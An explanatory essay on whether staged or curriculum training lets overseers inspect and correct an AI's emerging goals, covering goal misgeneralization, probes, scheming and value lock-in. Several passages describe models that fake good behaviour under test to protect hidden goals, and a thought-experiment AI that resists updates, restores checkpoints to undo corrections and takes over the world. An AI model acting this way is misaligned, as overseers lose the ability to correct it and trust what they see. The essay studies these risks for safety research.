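# Does staged developmental training make an AI's emerging goals easier to inspect and correct?

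## What staged training is, and what it would mean to inspect a goal

Staged training divides an AI system's training into ordered phases, each with its own tasks, data, rewards or bodily limits. Engineers have mostly used it to speed up learning or to teach a system something it otherwise could not learn. Some researchers now propose it as a form of oversight. They hope that if a system learns in stages, roughly as a child does, people will be able to see its emerging goals while it is still too weak to do much damage, and correct them in time. Others doubt that early goals reveal much about later ones, or that inspecting goals requires stages.

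Suppose a simulated mouse is trained in mazes and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the same corner. The mouse soon collects the reward almost every time, but its designers can't tell from this whether it has learned to seek cheese or to go to the corner. Both habits produce the same moves and the same score while the cheese stays in that corner. An overseer can distinguish them by moving the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a test of this kind, in which the agent ignored the moved cheese and went to the corner.

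Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in most training situations but differs from it elsewhere. Training can then lead to goal misgeneralization, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the proxy. The mouse, for example, still navigates well but goes to the empty corner.

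In their mathematics, a goal is a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does. An overseer of a finished system has no such rule to read and must infer the goal from behaviour. For the overseer, a goal is what the system's behaviour reliably steers towards across situations, including those where simpler explanations fail. A mouse that always turns left might end up in a corner by habit alone. If someone blocks its usual route and it finds another way to the same corner, habit no longer explains its behaviour.

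### From the child machine to the curriculum

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. As a faster method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind, with "little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and educating it. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Part of the teaching would use reward and punishment signals to make the events just before them more or less likely to recur. Reinforcement learning, the method that trains the mouse, works on much the same principle.

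Turing wanted education to save labour, and he did not expect it to make the machine easier to inspect. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He thought this would apply most strongly later in the machine's education, which is a reason to inspect it early, although he did not draw that conclusion.

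A similar plan came from robotics. In 2001 Weng, McClelland and colleagues proposed, in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, that engineers design a robot's body and a general developmental program, switch the robot on, and then "raise" it from infancy to adulthood through live interaction. The programmer does not know what tasks the robot's future owners will teach it. The robot must learn simple skills first, since it cannot learn to write if it cannot hold a pen. One of their prototypes, SAIL, learned to navigate corridors after people had pushed it through a building, and its trainers steered its behaviour with "good" and "bad" buttons.

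This field is now called developmental robotics. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, surveyed it and gave it two aims, testing theories of child development on robots and using developmental science to build better robots. Minoru Asada and colleagues published a further survey in 2009. Staging can apply to the learner's body as well as to its lessons. Lungarella and colleagues describe a theory of motor learning in which the learner first stiffens the outer joints, such as the wrist and ankle, and frees them once the basic movement works. They also warn that natural development looks like an orderly sequence only when viewed broadly. In detail, it has spurts and regressions, and perception and movement change at different rates.

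Curriculum learning, the third source, concerns the order of tasks or data, often from easy to hard. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with nested clauses. The network failed when trained on the whole language from the start. It succeeded when Elman split training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each and raised the share of complex sentences from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. It also succeeded when he used the whole language throughout but limited the network's memory, at first wiping it after every third or fourth word, then lengthening the interval until he stopped wiping it.

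*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the idea in machine learning and defined it formally. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples z that the learner should eventually master. At each step λ, which runs from 0 to 1, every example has a weight Wλ(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner draws examples from a distribution Qλ(z) proportional to Wλ(z)P(z). The sequence of distributions is a curriculum if, as λ increases, the entropy of Qλ (a measure of its variety) keeps rising and no example's weight falls. At λ = 1, all weights equal 1 and the learner trains on the full distribution P(z).

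This definition is narrower than common usage, which covers any chosen order of tasks or data. Elman's last phase, for example, dropped the simple sentences altogether, which breaks the rule about weights. The difference matters for goals because under the strict definition the early lessons stay in the training data to the end, whereas in a sequence of separate phases the later lessons can overwrite them. In both senses, the purpose was to improve performance. Bengio and colleagues looked for faster training and fewer errors on new examples. In a shape-recognition task, they got the best results by spending the first half of the allowed training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving to general shapes.

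*A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 document by the research company GoodAI, explicitly links staged training to safety. It suggests that a teacher who builds up general skills gradually might have better control over what a system learns, and that the system might then be less likely to discover a harmful strategy than one trained on a single objective.

### Designed stages, emergent stages and end-to-end training

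In all these proposals, a person decides where one phase ends and what the next contains. Training can also produce emergent stages, which are periods of stable behaviour that nobody designed. A stage transition is the rapid change from one stable pattern to another. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports both in a mouse of this kind, trained in one continuous run with an unchanging mix of levels.

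Staging is sometimes unnecessary, perhaps for a similar reason. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) returned to Elman's problem with similar networks and more elaborate languages, and their networks learned well when trained on the full language from the start. They argued that such networks learn simple regularities before complex ones without anyone arranging the order.

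End-to-end training, in this debate, means one continuous optimisation on the full task or data mix, with no designed order of stages. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase often means training all the parts of a system together.) Stages can still emerge during end-to-end training, but in staged training the designers set the boundaries. An overseer therefore knows when a boundary will come and can schedule an examination. But the system's goal won't necessarily change at that boundary, and may change halfway through a phase or not at all.

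Large language models blur the contrast further because their developers already train them in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In mid-training, it continues on a more selective mix, which may include mathematics, code or long documents. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent through example answers, human or automated judgements, and reinforcement learning on tasks. Developers chose this order for capability, cost and usefulness, and they can follow it without establishing what a model pursues before the next phase begins. A pretrained model is also unlike an infant, because it has already absorbed a large part of what people have written. Staging for oversight would have to be stricter, with phases that limit what the system can do until its overseers have inspected its goals and are satisfied.

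### How an overseer inspects a goal

The most direct method is a test that separates rival goals, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues define what such a test requires. In the mouse example, the true goal is the cheese and the proxy is the corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy, or way of acting, that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a maze never penalises a perfect corner-seeker. A maze is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true reward by more than a chosen margin, C. The inspector has to find or build distinguishing mazes and run the mouse in them. The training score is a poor substitute because, if one maze in a hundred is distinguishing, a skilled corner-seeker misses the cheese in at most one run in a hundred, which looks like ordinary error.

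Such tests can only distinguish between goals that somebody has thought of. Moving the cheese can show whether the network seeks the cheese or the corner, but not whether it seeks cheese in particular or anything yellow. The result may also vary from one maze to the next. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) documents a single trained network that goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Testing that network in only one maze would have seemed conclusive but been misleading, wherever the network went.

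Testing also assumes that a system behaves under test as it would elsewhere. This assumption is harmless for the mouse but doubtful for a model with situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training or under test and can use that knowledge. Such a model could behave well because it has recognised the test. Early inspection is appealing largely because it might let researchers examine a system before it can do this.

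With a probe, researchers record the network's internal activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) and train a simple classifier to predict some fact from them, such as which part of the maze holds the cheese. If the classifier succeeds on new mazes, the activations carry that information. This doesn't show that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, because a mouse on its way to the corner can also register the cheese's location. To learn whether the information guides behaviour, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the mouse changes course.

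Some robots store their goals explicitly, which makes inspection easier because an overseer can read a log of them. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between purposes, desires and goals. A purpose is what the designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers. A desire is the robot's own general representation of that purpose, which engineers may build in or the robot may learn. A goal is a particular state that would satisfy the desire in the robot's present surroundings, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case. A log can show that the robot is working towards bananas in the basket, but even a perfectly legible log does not solve the problem of matching the robot's desire to the user's purpose, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the purpose-desire alignment problem.

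### How an overseer corrects a goal

Correction usually starts with the reward or the data. If the mouse has learned to seek the corner, its trainers can put the cheese elsewhere more often, so that seeking the corner is no longer rewarded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this remedy assumes trainers can train in situations that distinguish the true goal from its rivals, once they have identified them, and that the reward there reliably favours the true goal. These assumptions are easy to meet in a maze, but harder to meet when a system's rival goals produce different behaviour only in rare or dangerous circumstances, or when the people who set the reward are themselves unsure of the right behaviour.

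Reward also conveys little information. Turing observed that a teacher with no other means of communication can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. In his example, a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore also wanted an "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. Trainers of language models have such a channel, since they can use written instructions and worked examples as well as scores.

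Trainers must also decide where to restart. They can continue training the current system on new data, retrain from the beginning, or return to a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. If they have a checkpoint from before the corner habit formed, they can resume training from it with the cheese in more varied places. Trainers can also test checkpoints, and they can save them at any interval during an end-to-end run, so checkpoints do not depend on designed stages. Whichever option they choose, trainers need to repeat the inspection on mazes they did not use for the correction, because the mouse may have swapped one proxy for another, such as a list of the places where cheese has recently turned up.

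### Four claims to keep apart

Arguments for staged training tend to mix four separate claims: that a goal is visible early, that it predicts the later goal, that overseers can change the early goal, and that staged training does better in these respects than end-to-end training. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

To show that a goal is visible early, researchers need an immature system that consistently passes or fails tests designed to tell goals apart, in a way that habit or incompetence cannot explain. An immature system may not have a settled goal yet. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, describes childhood as a protected period of broad search that comes before focused, goal-directed planning. If a machine's early training resembled that, overseers who inspected it at that stage might see only exploration.

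A clear early reading of a system's goal may not predict its final goal. A mouse, for example, may clearly seek the corner in its first hour of training and the cheese by its tenth. To test whether early readings are predictive, researchers would have to follow systems through training and show that these readings improve their forecast of the final goal beyond what they could have guessed from the reward and the data alone.

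Whether overseers can change a goal is a causal question, so researchers need to intervene in some training runs, leave others alone, and test both groups at the end of training. A change seen only the next day is weak evidence, because an early goal that overseers can easily change may change just as easily in response to whatever the next phase rewards.

The comparison with end-to-end training is the most demanding, and the case for staging as a method depends on it. Both kinds of system should reach similar ability on similar computing budgets, and inspectors should spend as much effort on the checkpoints of the continuous run as on the boundaries of the staged one. The quality of the baseline can decide the result. Staging looked indispensable in Elman's experiments because the unstaged network had failed. Rohde and Plaut searched widely for good training settings, then ran 240 trials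 across six versions of their language. Starting with simple sentences did not produce better results in any of the six.

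## The case for stages: shape goals while the system is still simple

Supporters of staged training want to shape a system's goals while it is still too simple to fake them. The mouse in the maze, for example, can't pretend to prefer cheese because it has no concept of being trained.

The argument for stages starts from the claim that a system too simple to game its training will show its real dispositions in well-designed tests. Trainers can then penalise a wrong goal, and the system does nothing to hide or defend it. Once the right goal is in place, later training adds skills that serve it, so the goal carries forward as the system grows more capable. The system therefore has no reason to deceive its trainers by the time it is able to.

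Researchers can now check the first two steps on small systems. The third step is a forecast, and the argument depends mostly on it.

### Teaching before the "deadline of control"

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, built a research programme on this argument in the 2010s. He was concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly changes itself and gets better at making further changes. Other researchers hoped to prove mathematically that each change would be safe. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber replied that a proof would be little help if the designers had given the system a flawed goal, since the system might then get better and better at pursuing that goal.

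Their alternative, experience-based AI, starts from a small seed of hand-written code and grows by repeatedly changing its own knowledge. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, specified that each change should be small, tentative and reversible, and should add to what is already there. The system rates its changes over time, keeps those that experience supports and drops the rest.

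Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, describes how people are meant to teach the system as it grows. Teachers choose what to teach and in what order, test what the system has understood, and then move on, reteach the material, or redesign the system. They work in a controlled setting where mistakes do little harm. They also put the system under pressure to see whether it keeps to its constraints when that is difficult. A delivery robot, for example, might have to choose between arriving late and driving through a flower bed.

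A system can't reliably respect a constraint it doesn't understand. In *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink therefore ranks understanding by four abilities of increasing strength: predicting a thing, achieving goals that involve it, explaining it, and recreating it. A robot that can predict its wheels will crush flowers but can't plan a route around them has only the weakest of these abilities.

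Steunebrink also gave a reason for finishing this education early. He argued that people can directly control a system only if they, with their tools, are at least as powerful as it is. A stronger system has to control itself, so its values must settle before it could stop someone from switching it off, whether by force or by persuasion. He called this point the "deadline of control". It is hard to locate, because a system's power to persuade may grow gradually, and its teachers may not notice when it has grown enough. A prototype called AERA gave a proof of concept for the architecture, but Steunebrink said in Kumar's profile that a lot of work remained on how to teach ethical values and test for them.

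### The period before situational awareness

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points to a deadline that could arrive much sooner, when a model gains situational awareness. He asks whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training as a way to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer understands that it is in training, has a goal that extends beyond the current episode, and expects to achieve more of that goal if it earns high reward for now. (An episode here is the period whose results can directly affect how training changes the model.)

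Suppose trainers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to collect as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. The two goals earn the same reward as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later. Trainers can separate them by offering that choice and penalising the model if it gives up coins now for a larger number after the ten minutes. Before it develops situational awareness, a model that seeks coins over all time will tend to make that trade, and training will push against its goal.

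Once it has situational awareness, the same model may turn the offer down. It can work out that accepting would lead its trainers to change its goal, and that it will collect more coins in the long run by keeping the goal and waiting. The trainers then see the answer they wanted, even though the model still has the goal they were trying to remove.

Long-range goals can also reduce a model's reward without any special test. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter asking the world to solve it sometime in the next century. If the model's only goal is for somebody to eventually solve the problem, the letter may be a sensible use of its time, but the model gets a low score.

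Carlsmith is cautious about how much this period offers. Training often has what he calls slack, meaning it tolerates behaviour that falls somewhat short of the best possible score. A long-range goal may survive if it reduces reward only slightly or if the trainers' tests miss it. A troublesome goal may also form after the period has ended. In another of his examples, an AI scientist already understands its training but doesn't yet game it. Its goals keep changing until it wants to understand as much of the universe as it can, and it starts gaming its training only then, so an early inspection would have found nothing wrong.

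The coin test also requires the model to know that coins can come after the ten minutes, since otherwise it can't reveal a preference about them. Carlsmith notes that not knowing this is one reason a model might acquire the all-time goal. Trainers therefore have to test the model after it understands the trade but before it understands why they are offering it. Nobody knows in advance how long that interval will last, or whether it will exist in a model that learns both things from the same text.

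### A plan for an agent that seeks diamonds

Some alignment researchers have worked through the argument using a deliberately odd goal, making a lot of diamonds. Diamonds are easier to specify than human values, but the exercise still tests whether trainers can give an AI a goal of their choosing. The plan is to make the AI care about diamonds early in training, preserve that concern until the AI can protect it itself, and then let the AI use its full abilities to make diamonds. In this scenario the AI takes over the world and kills everyone, which the researchers accept because they are asking only whether the chosen goal survives.

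The AI starts as a large pretrained network that already has a concept of a diamond. It learns to control a robot body by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Trainers then use reinforcement learning to reward the robot for approaching diamonds. The robot may now have learned to approach diamonds, gems or anything shiny.

To separate these possibilities, the trainers replace the diamond with, for example, a sapphire, a shiny white object, a small object or five chairs, and penalise the robot for approaching them. A robot that goes to anything shiny loses reward when it approaches the sapphire, and one that goes to anything small loses reward when it approaches the small object. The trainers can also examine the network's activations and choose replacements so that only its diamond concept distinguishes the rewarded cases from the penalised ones.

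The plan depends on making these swaps early, while the robot still reacts more or less by reflex to what is in front of it. It hasn't learned to link its reasoning from one moment to the next, and it knows nothing about the training process. It therefore can't avoid the sapphire just to keep training from changing its fondness for shiny things, so each reward or penalty acts on its actual tendencies.

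The robot then goes through a curriculum in which it walks to a diamond, wins simulated games of chess, and solves harder and harder mazes, with a diamond nearby at the end of each success. The trainers expect its early interest in diamonds to last because, if that interest helped the robot get through a maze, reinforcement learning would strengthen it along with the new maze-solving skill. An interest in mazes would also grow, but only in mazes, whereas every task rewards the interest in diamonds. When the robot later learns to plan, its interest in diamonds is already there to guide its plans.

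This account doesn't require perfect training, because an occasional mistaken reward would strengthen a stray habit only a little. The finished AI would also have weaker motives, such as winning games, gaining approval and gaining power. The motive to gain power is more worrying, because power is useful in so many tasks that the AI may come to seek it for its own sake. The maze network that sought the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others suggests that even a small system can have mixed motives. An overseer would have to learn which motive prevails when they conflict, and a test with a diamond and a sapphire doesn't show how the robot would choose between a diamond and more power.

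The plan's supporters are unsure what would happen when the AI's picture of itself changes. An AI that began as a robot in a room might discover that it is software running on thousands of computers. If it had learned to value being near diamonds, it isn't clear what "near" would then mean, or whether the old motive would still affect its choices. The plan is a thought experiment, but researchers could try its early steps, which come long before any superhuman ability, on existing agents.

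### Whether pretraining closes the window

The coin test and the swapped objects both work only if the learner doesn't understand its training. But the diamond-seeking robot begins as a large pretrained network, and a pretrained language model has already read a great deal about machine learning. If trainers begin to shape goals only after pretraining, the model may already understand too much about its training for the argument to apply.

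Carlsmith divides the relevant knowledge into general and self-locating information. General information covers how the world works, including how developers train AI systems. Self-locating information covers the model's own situation, such as which model it is, who is training it and what they reward. Pretraining clearly supplies general information. He is less sure that it supplies self-locating information, because a model can learn to predict web pages well without applying anything in them to itself.

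Carlsmith still expects self-locating knowledge to appear by default in many useful systems, because their jobs require it. A robot butler must know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and must know its own abilities to judge which tasks to accept. An office assistant that answers email needs to know the date, the user and the situation. A model might also need little of this knowledge to start scheming. Even without knowing who it is or what the date is, it could reason that performing well now will probably serve its goals.

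Researchers who consider scheming very unlikely have a reply. They list four properties that a model needs before it can deceive its trainers in this way:

- It pursues goals in the outside world.
- Its goals reach beyond the current episode.
- It understands the goal that its trainers intend.
- It has situational awareness.

They think the order in which these properties appear matters more than how early a model learns about AI training. The danger is that a model settles on a proxy goal before it understands the intended one. Once it understands what its trainers want, it can act as if it shares that goal while keeping its own.

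On this account, pretraining makes a safer order more likely because a language model learns what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical limits before it pursues much of anything. When trainers then tell it what they want, it already has the concepts to understand them, and training only has to connect its behaviour to one of those concepts to increase reward. Building and maintaining a separate proxy goal would take extra work and bring no benefit, provided that the training examples distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

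The model's understanding doesn't have to be perfect. Imagine two models that share the same slightly mistaken idea of ethical norms. One aims to follow the norms as it understands them. It can't fake having its trainers' goal, because it sees no difference between that goal and its own. When its mistakes reduce its reward, training improves both its understanding and its goal. The other model's goal is to make paperclips, and it follows the norms only to satisfy its trainers. Training also corrects its understanding of the norms, but doesn't change its goal.

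By this reasoning, knowledge about AI training does little harm by itself, because a model without a long-range goal gains nothing by waiting. Training is also unlikely to create such a goal for the sake of deception, because it changes a model in small steps that each improve the present score. A slightly longer time horizon would distract the model from its current task but still be far too short to make deception worthwhile. Supporters put the chance of such deception below 1% for AI powerful enough to transform society.

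Carlsmith's estimate is about 25%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since his applies to a model that is already goal-directed, situationally aware and trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. But he also disagrees about some of the steps. He takes the point about small changes seriously but doesn't find it decisive, because people have poor intuitions about what small changes can achieve in a system with a vast number of adjustable parts. He compares this to the mistaken intuition that eyes could not have evolved. A long-range goal might also arise without any push towards deception, since goals don't naturally come with time limits. A model that learns to solve the problem it has been given may still have the solution as a goal after the five minutes allowed for the task.

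The reply treats pretraining as a useful first stage, in which the model acquires concepts before goals, rather than as a threat to early shaping. It works best for language, where developers have plenty of text, and less well for robots, where comparable data are scarcer. To keep the safer order, developers would also have to make sure that a model has adopted the intended goal on short tasks before giving it long ones. But they want agents that can carry out long projects, and they have commercial reasons to train long-range goals directly. The reply therefore supports staged training that includes an inspection before the tasks get longer. The inspection is still needed because a model can understand what its trainers want and pursue something else, as the paperclip model does.

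### Starting with dangerous training and moving to safer training

Designers can also use stages to move a system away from the kinds of training most likely to produce bad goals. One such proposal compares four training regimes. In the safest, a language model learns to answer questions correctly. It has no experience of acting in the world and may not pursue goals at all, but many researchers have doubted that this training alone could produce general intelligence. The second regime is reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games, which should produce limited goals but may teach skills that don't transfer. The third is reinforcement learning on general tasks in large, long-running simulations, which teaches broader skills but also rewards large-scale goals. The fourth is competition among many agents. It is the easiest route to general intelligence because each agent faces ever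 better opponents, and the most dangerous because agents may learn deception, manipulation or aggression to beat them.

Under this proposal, training starts in the most dangerous regimes and moves towards the safest as the system becomes more competent. This assumes that the safer regimes are hard to learn from mainly at the start. A system that already understands objects and can explore intelligently might learn quickly from language alone, much as Helen Keller earned a university degree despite becoming deaf and blind before she was two. Earlier training would prepare the AI to learn in the way that evolution had prepared her brain.

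The proposal also assumes that the system won't keep the motives it learned through competition. Developers might make this more likely by finding and removing the part of the network that drives the system's pursuit of goals, then letting a new one develop under safer training. They would have to separate the system's goals from its knowledge, and nobody knows how cleanly they could do that in a large network.

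The diamond plan depends on the opposite assumption, that early motives last. Each assumption could hold for different motives or kinds of network, but a developer can't rely on only the good early learning persisting. Whether early motives last depends on path dependence, the degree to which a finished system reflects the order of its training as well as its final objective.

The ranking is open to doubt. To write a good advertising slogan, a question-answering system needs a working model of human psychology and a way to search for words that increase sales. Asking it hard enough questions may therefore encourage the kind of goal pursuit the regime was supposed to avoid. Language model developers have mostly gone in the opposite direction anyway, from predicting text to acting on increasingly open-ended tasks.

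### Teaching values at every stage

In two proposals from 2025, researchers object to the usual practice of building a model's abilities first and training its values afterwards. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, compares this with trying to civilise an adult raised by wolves, and considers the AI's case worse because the model already has enormous knowledge. He argues that late training leaves only a thin layer of good behaviour over whatever the model learned before. Users can get through that layer with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training.

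Minai would train an agent in stages of increasing perceptual, cognitive and behavioural complexity, teaching it values at each stage suited to what it can understand and do. He points out that people house-train a dog while its behaviour is still simple, and suggests that a child who learns to avoid tantrums is more likely to become a responsible adult. The early lesson keeps limiting the learner's choices as its abilities grow. Minai values the early period because the agent's values can then begin to govern each new ability as soon as it appears, whereas Carlsmith values it because tests are more trustworthy then.

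He aims only for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect about the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He thinks nothing better is possible for a generally intelligent agent, because the autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning that make it useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. He accepts that even deeply learned values may fail under stress or bad influence.

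Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply a similar idea to the text on which developers pretrain language models. They want to replace "model training" with "model raising", and they suggest five changes:

- **A first-person perspective.** A single "I" observes everything in the training text. The model would not simply receive the text of *Moby Dick*, but would read that "I" am reading it today.
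- **Lived experience.** Facts arrive through events that carry values. A kind grandfather might explain forestry and, along the way, teach the need to look after the land.
- **Social interaction.** The "I" takes part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- **A scaffolded order.** Simple definitions of honesty come first, then historical cases of corruption, then difficult dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
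- **Early commitment.** The text expresses the chosen values from the very first word.

Only the scaffolded order is strictly staging. A developer could make the other four changes and still shuffle the text at random, so even if the whole package worked, that wouldn't show that the stages had helped.

Rewriting so much text by hand is impossible, so Aydin and colleagues would have an existing model do it. This teacher model would work in a protected setting, where no one was trying to manipulate it, and would pass on its knowledge and values together. Aydin and colleagues expect the new model to hold those values more firmly than its teacher does. If they are right, the new model would presumably also hold the teacher's mistakes more firmly, so it is important to examine the teacher first.

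Neither Minai nor Aydin and colleagues report an experiment. Both rely heavily on the comparison with childhood, and Minai himself gives a reason to be wary of it. He expects advanced AI agents to be far stranger to us than any animal, with different bodies, needs and senses, so he wants engineers to build agents that work more like brains. The comparison is weaker for today's language models, which lack most of the brain-like features he has in mind. Researchers can test his central claim, that values taught early go deeper than values taught late, for instance by varying when safety data enter a model's training.

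Such tests would have to measure more than how a model talks. A model that has read billions of words from a kindly narrator may become very good at sounding kind. Its overseers would still need to test it in situations where sounding kind and acting kindly require different behavior, just as the mouse's overseers had to move the cheese.

### Lasting values and correctable values

Early shaping aims to produce lasting values, and in the diamond story they last because the AI protects them. Once it understands how training changes it, it can predict that an update which weakens its interest in diamonds will lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent the update. It might block certain changes, limit the strength of competing motives or return to an earlier checkpoint when its values begin to drift. If trainers discovered at this point that they had chosen the wrong goal, the AI could undo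 their corrections by restoring a checkpoint, a method they might have used to correct it.

Playing along with training may not protect the AI's goals. Carlsmith doubts that it would do so reliably, because those goals may be a tangle of habits and impulses that training keeps altering along with everything else. But in the diamond story, this would mean the plan had failed, since the same changes that leave room for correction could also wear away the goal the trainers wanted.

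Others who make this argument also want values that resist change. In *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink describes a "sensitivity period" in which a young system readily accepts new constraints. It becomes less open over time, and its constraints turn into stable values that it must protect, even against people who give it tasks that would violate them. He saw that this gave early teachers great power and suggested laws on who may teach "baby AGIs" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Minai wants an agent to find it "mentally intolerable" to violate or erase its values. Aydin and colleagues hope to make a model's values very hard to separate from its knowledge and skills, which they acknowledge would make the model harder to adapt to new purposes.

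Values like these would help against someone who steals a model and tries to retrain it for fraud. They could also obstruct the model's legitimate overseers, who may need to retrain it to fix their own mistakes. Minai wants correction to remain possible, and he lists tolerance of instruction and correction among the benefits of building agents that understand humans and that humans can understand. But he doesn't explain how an agent that can't bear to lose a value would tolerate someone correcting that value.

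Developers might reconcile the two aims by making acceptance of correction one of the first values a system learns. That value would have to last while leaving the others open to change, and take priority over them in a conflict. A diamond-seeking AI that also accepts correction faces such a conflict whenever its overseers want fewer diamonds, and the curriculum in the diamond story strengthens its interest in diamonds at every step.

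Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber assume that human designers and teachers lack the wisdom to raise a flawlessly benevolent intelligence. If they are right, a system's values may need correcting after early training. An experiment on early shaping therefore has to measure both whether the intended goal survives later training and whether authorised overseers can still change it afterwards. These need separate measurements because a method could do very well on the first and badly on the second.

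## The case against: early goals may not last, or may last too well

The case for staged training depends on the prediction that a goal learned early will persist as a system grows more capable. Some critics expect early training to have little lasting effect, while others expect its effects to last, including the ones that overseers would most like to remove.

### Upbringing works on a brain built to respond to it

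Comparisons with childhood assume that the treatment that makes a child kind would do something similar to a machine. Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, and Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, debated this assumption in a conversation published in 2023. Yudkowsky rejects it, and compared upbringing to the cold weather that makes some animals grow thicker coats. These animals must be able to sense the cold and respond by growing fur, which takes more inherited machinery than growing a thick coat all year round. Cold weather won't produce fur in a species that lacks this machinery.

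A parent's praise or scolding may work in the same way, by triggering responses that evolution built into children. If so, an engineer who copied only the praise and scolding would leave out the responses that make them work. Children also add a great deal to what they receive. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages, for example, turn it into a language with a full grammar. A chess program given a child's upbringing would still know only chess, because it isn't built to learn anything else.

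The genetic information behind human social instincts is also very compact. Yudkowsky estimated that the genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which perhaps 7.5 megabytes specify the brain's wiring. Social instincts therefore had to evolve through small additions to what was already there. For instance, an animal that predicts others by imagining itself in their place needs only a little more to feel some of what it imagines them feeling, and this sympathy helps it win allies. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score, with no comparable limit on how much information can shape the result.

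Alexander asked whether engineers could copy the brain's structure and give it a child's experiences. He then realised that he had treated two processes as one. Evolution sets up the human learner and childhood teaches it, whereas in a neural network a single training process has to do both.

Alexander also suggested that honesty might not need a special instinct. Suppose a five-year-old steals a cookie and her parents punish her. She could learn never to steal, or to steal only when she won't get caught. But she is bad at judging when she won't get caught, so "never steal" works better. She settles on that rule and doesn't revise it when she is old enough to steal successfully. Supporters of early shaping hope that an AI will likewise adopt a rule while it is too simple to cheat successfully, and keep the rule as it becomes more capable.

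Yudkowsky replied that people do have instincts about cheating. For example, they solve a logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching a cheat than when it uses abstract symbols. But he conceded that a child could learn a more arbitrary rule in the way Alexander described, such as never pressing a red button, and never discover that it is fine to press it together with a blue one. Early shaping might therefore work in a machine with no human instincts, provided that the machine stops experimenting, because an agent that keeps trying random actions will eventually press both buttons together.

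The best reply to Yudkowsky is that today's language models aren't arbitrary minds, because they have learned from human writing how people think about theft, guilt and promises. A lesson about honesty can build on that. Training text about AI also affects how a model behaves, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that this influence weakens during post-training but persists. Still, a model can learn to predict a motive without having it. A model trained only to predict text will write "I'm hungry" where a person would probably say it, regardless of whether its own battery is low.

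This reply has a drawback for staged training, since a model that has read so much may already understand how developers train it. A robot that starts with little knowledge is easier to inspect, but its teachers have fewer human concepts to work with.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against the diamond plan's object swaps, because they depend on how rewards and penalties change a network, not on the network resembling a child. Researchers can study those changes directly.

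### Early motives may harden

Other alignment researchers worry that goals learned early will be too hard to change. A network may build later skills on top of earlier ones, so removing an old motive would damage the abilities that depend on it. Long training may also spread an old motive across many parts of the network, leaving no single place to correct it.

The danger depends on what the early stages reward. Animals evolved strong attractions and aversions long before any of them could plan. An animal that could predict a predator's leap perfectly but had no aversion to being eaten would leave few descendants. Most social motives seem to have evolved later, although social insects are an exception, since they cooperate without much individual flexibility.

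A curriculum that starts with agents competing for resources could reproduce this order, teaching them to survive and acquire resources before they learn to cooperate. The proposal to begin with dangerous training and move towards safer training is especially prone to this problem. If developers later retrained such an agent to run a company, it might learn to behave as the job requires while still wanting to hoard power.

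Trainers might try to cancel an unwanted motive by rewarding opposite behaviour in different tasks, but this doesn't work well for motives that help with almost every task. Suppose they reward an agent for building towers in half its tasks and for demolishing them in the other half. These rewards give the agent no overall push to value towers. But pulleys, levers and teammates help with both jobs, so both kinds of task strengthen its motive to acquire them.

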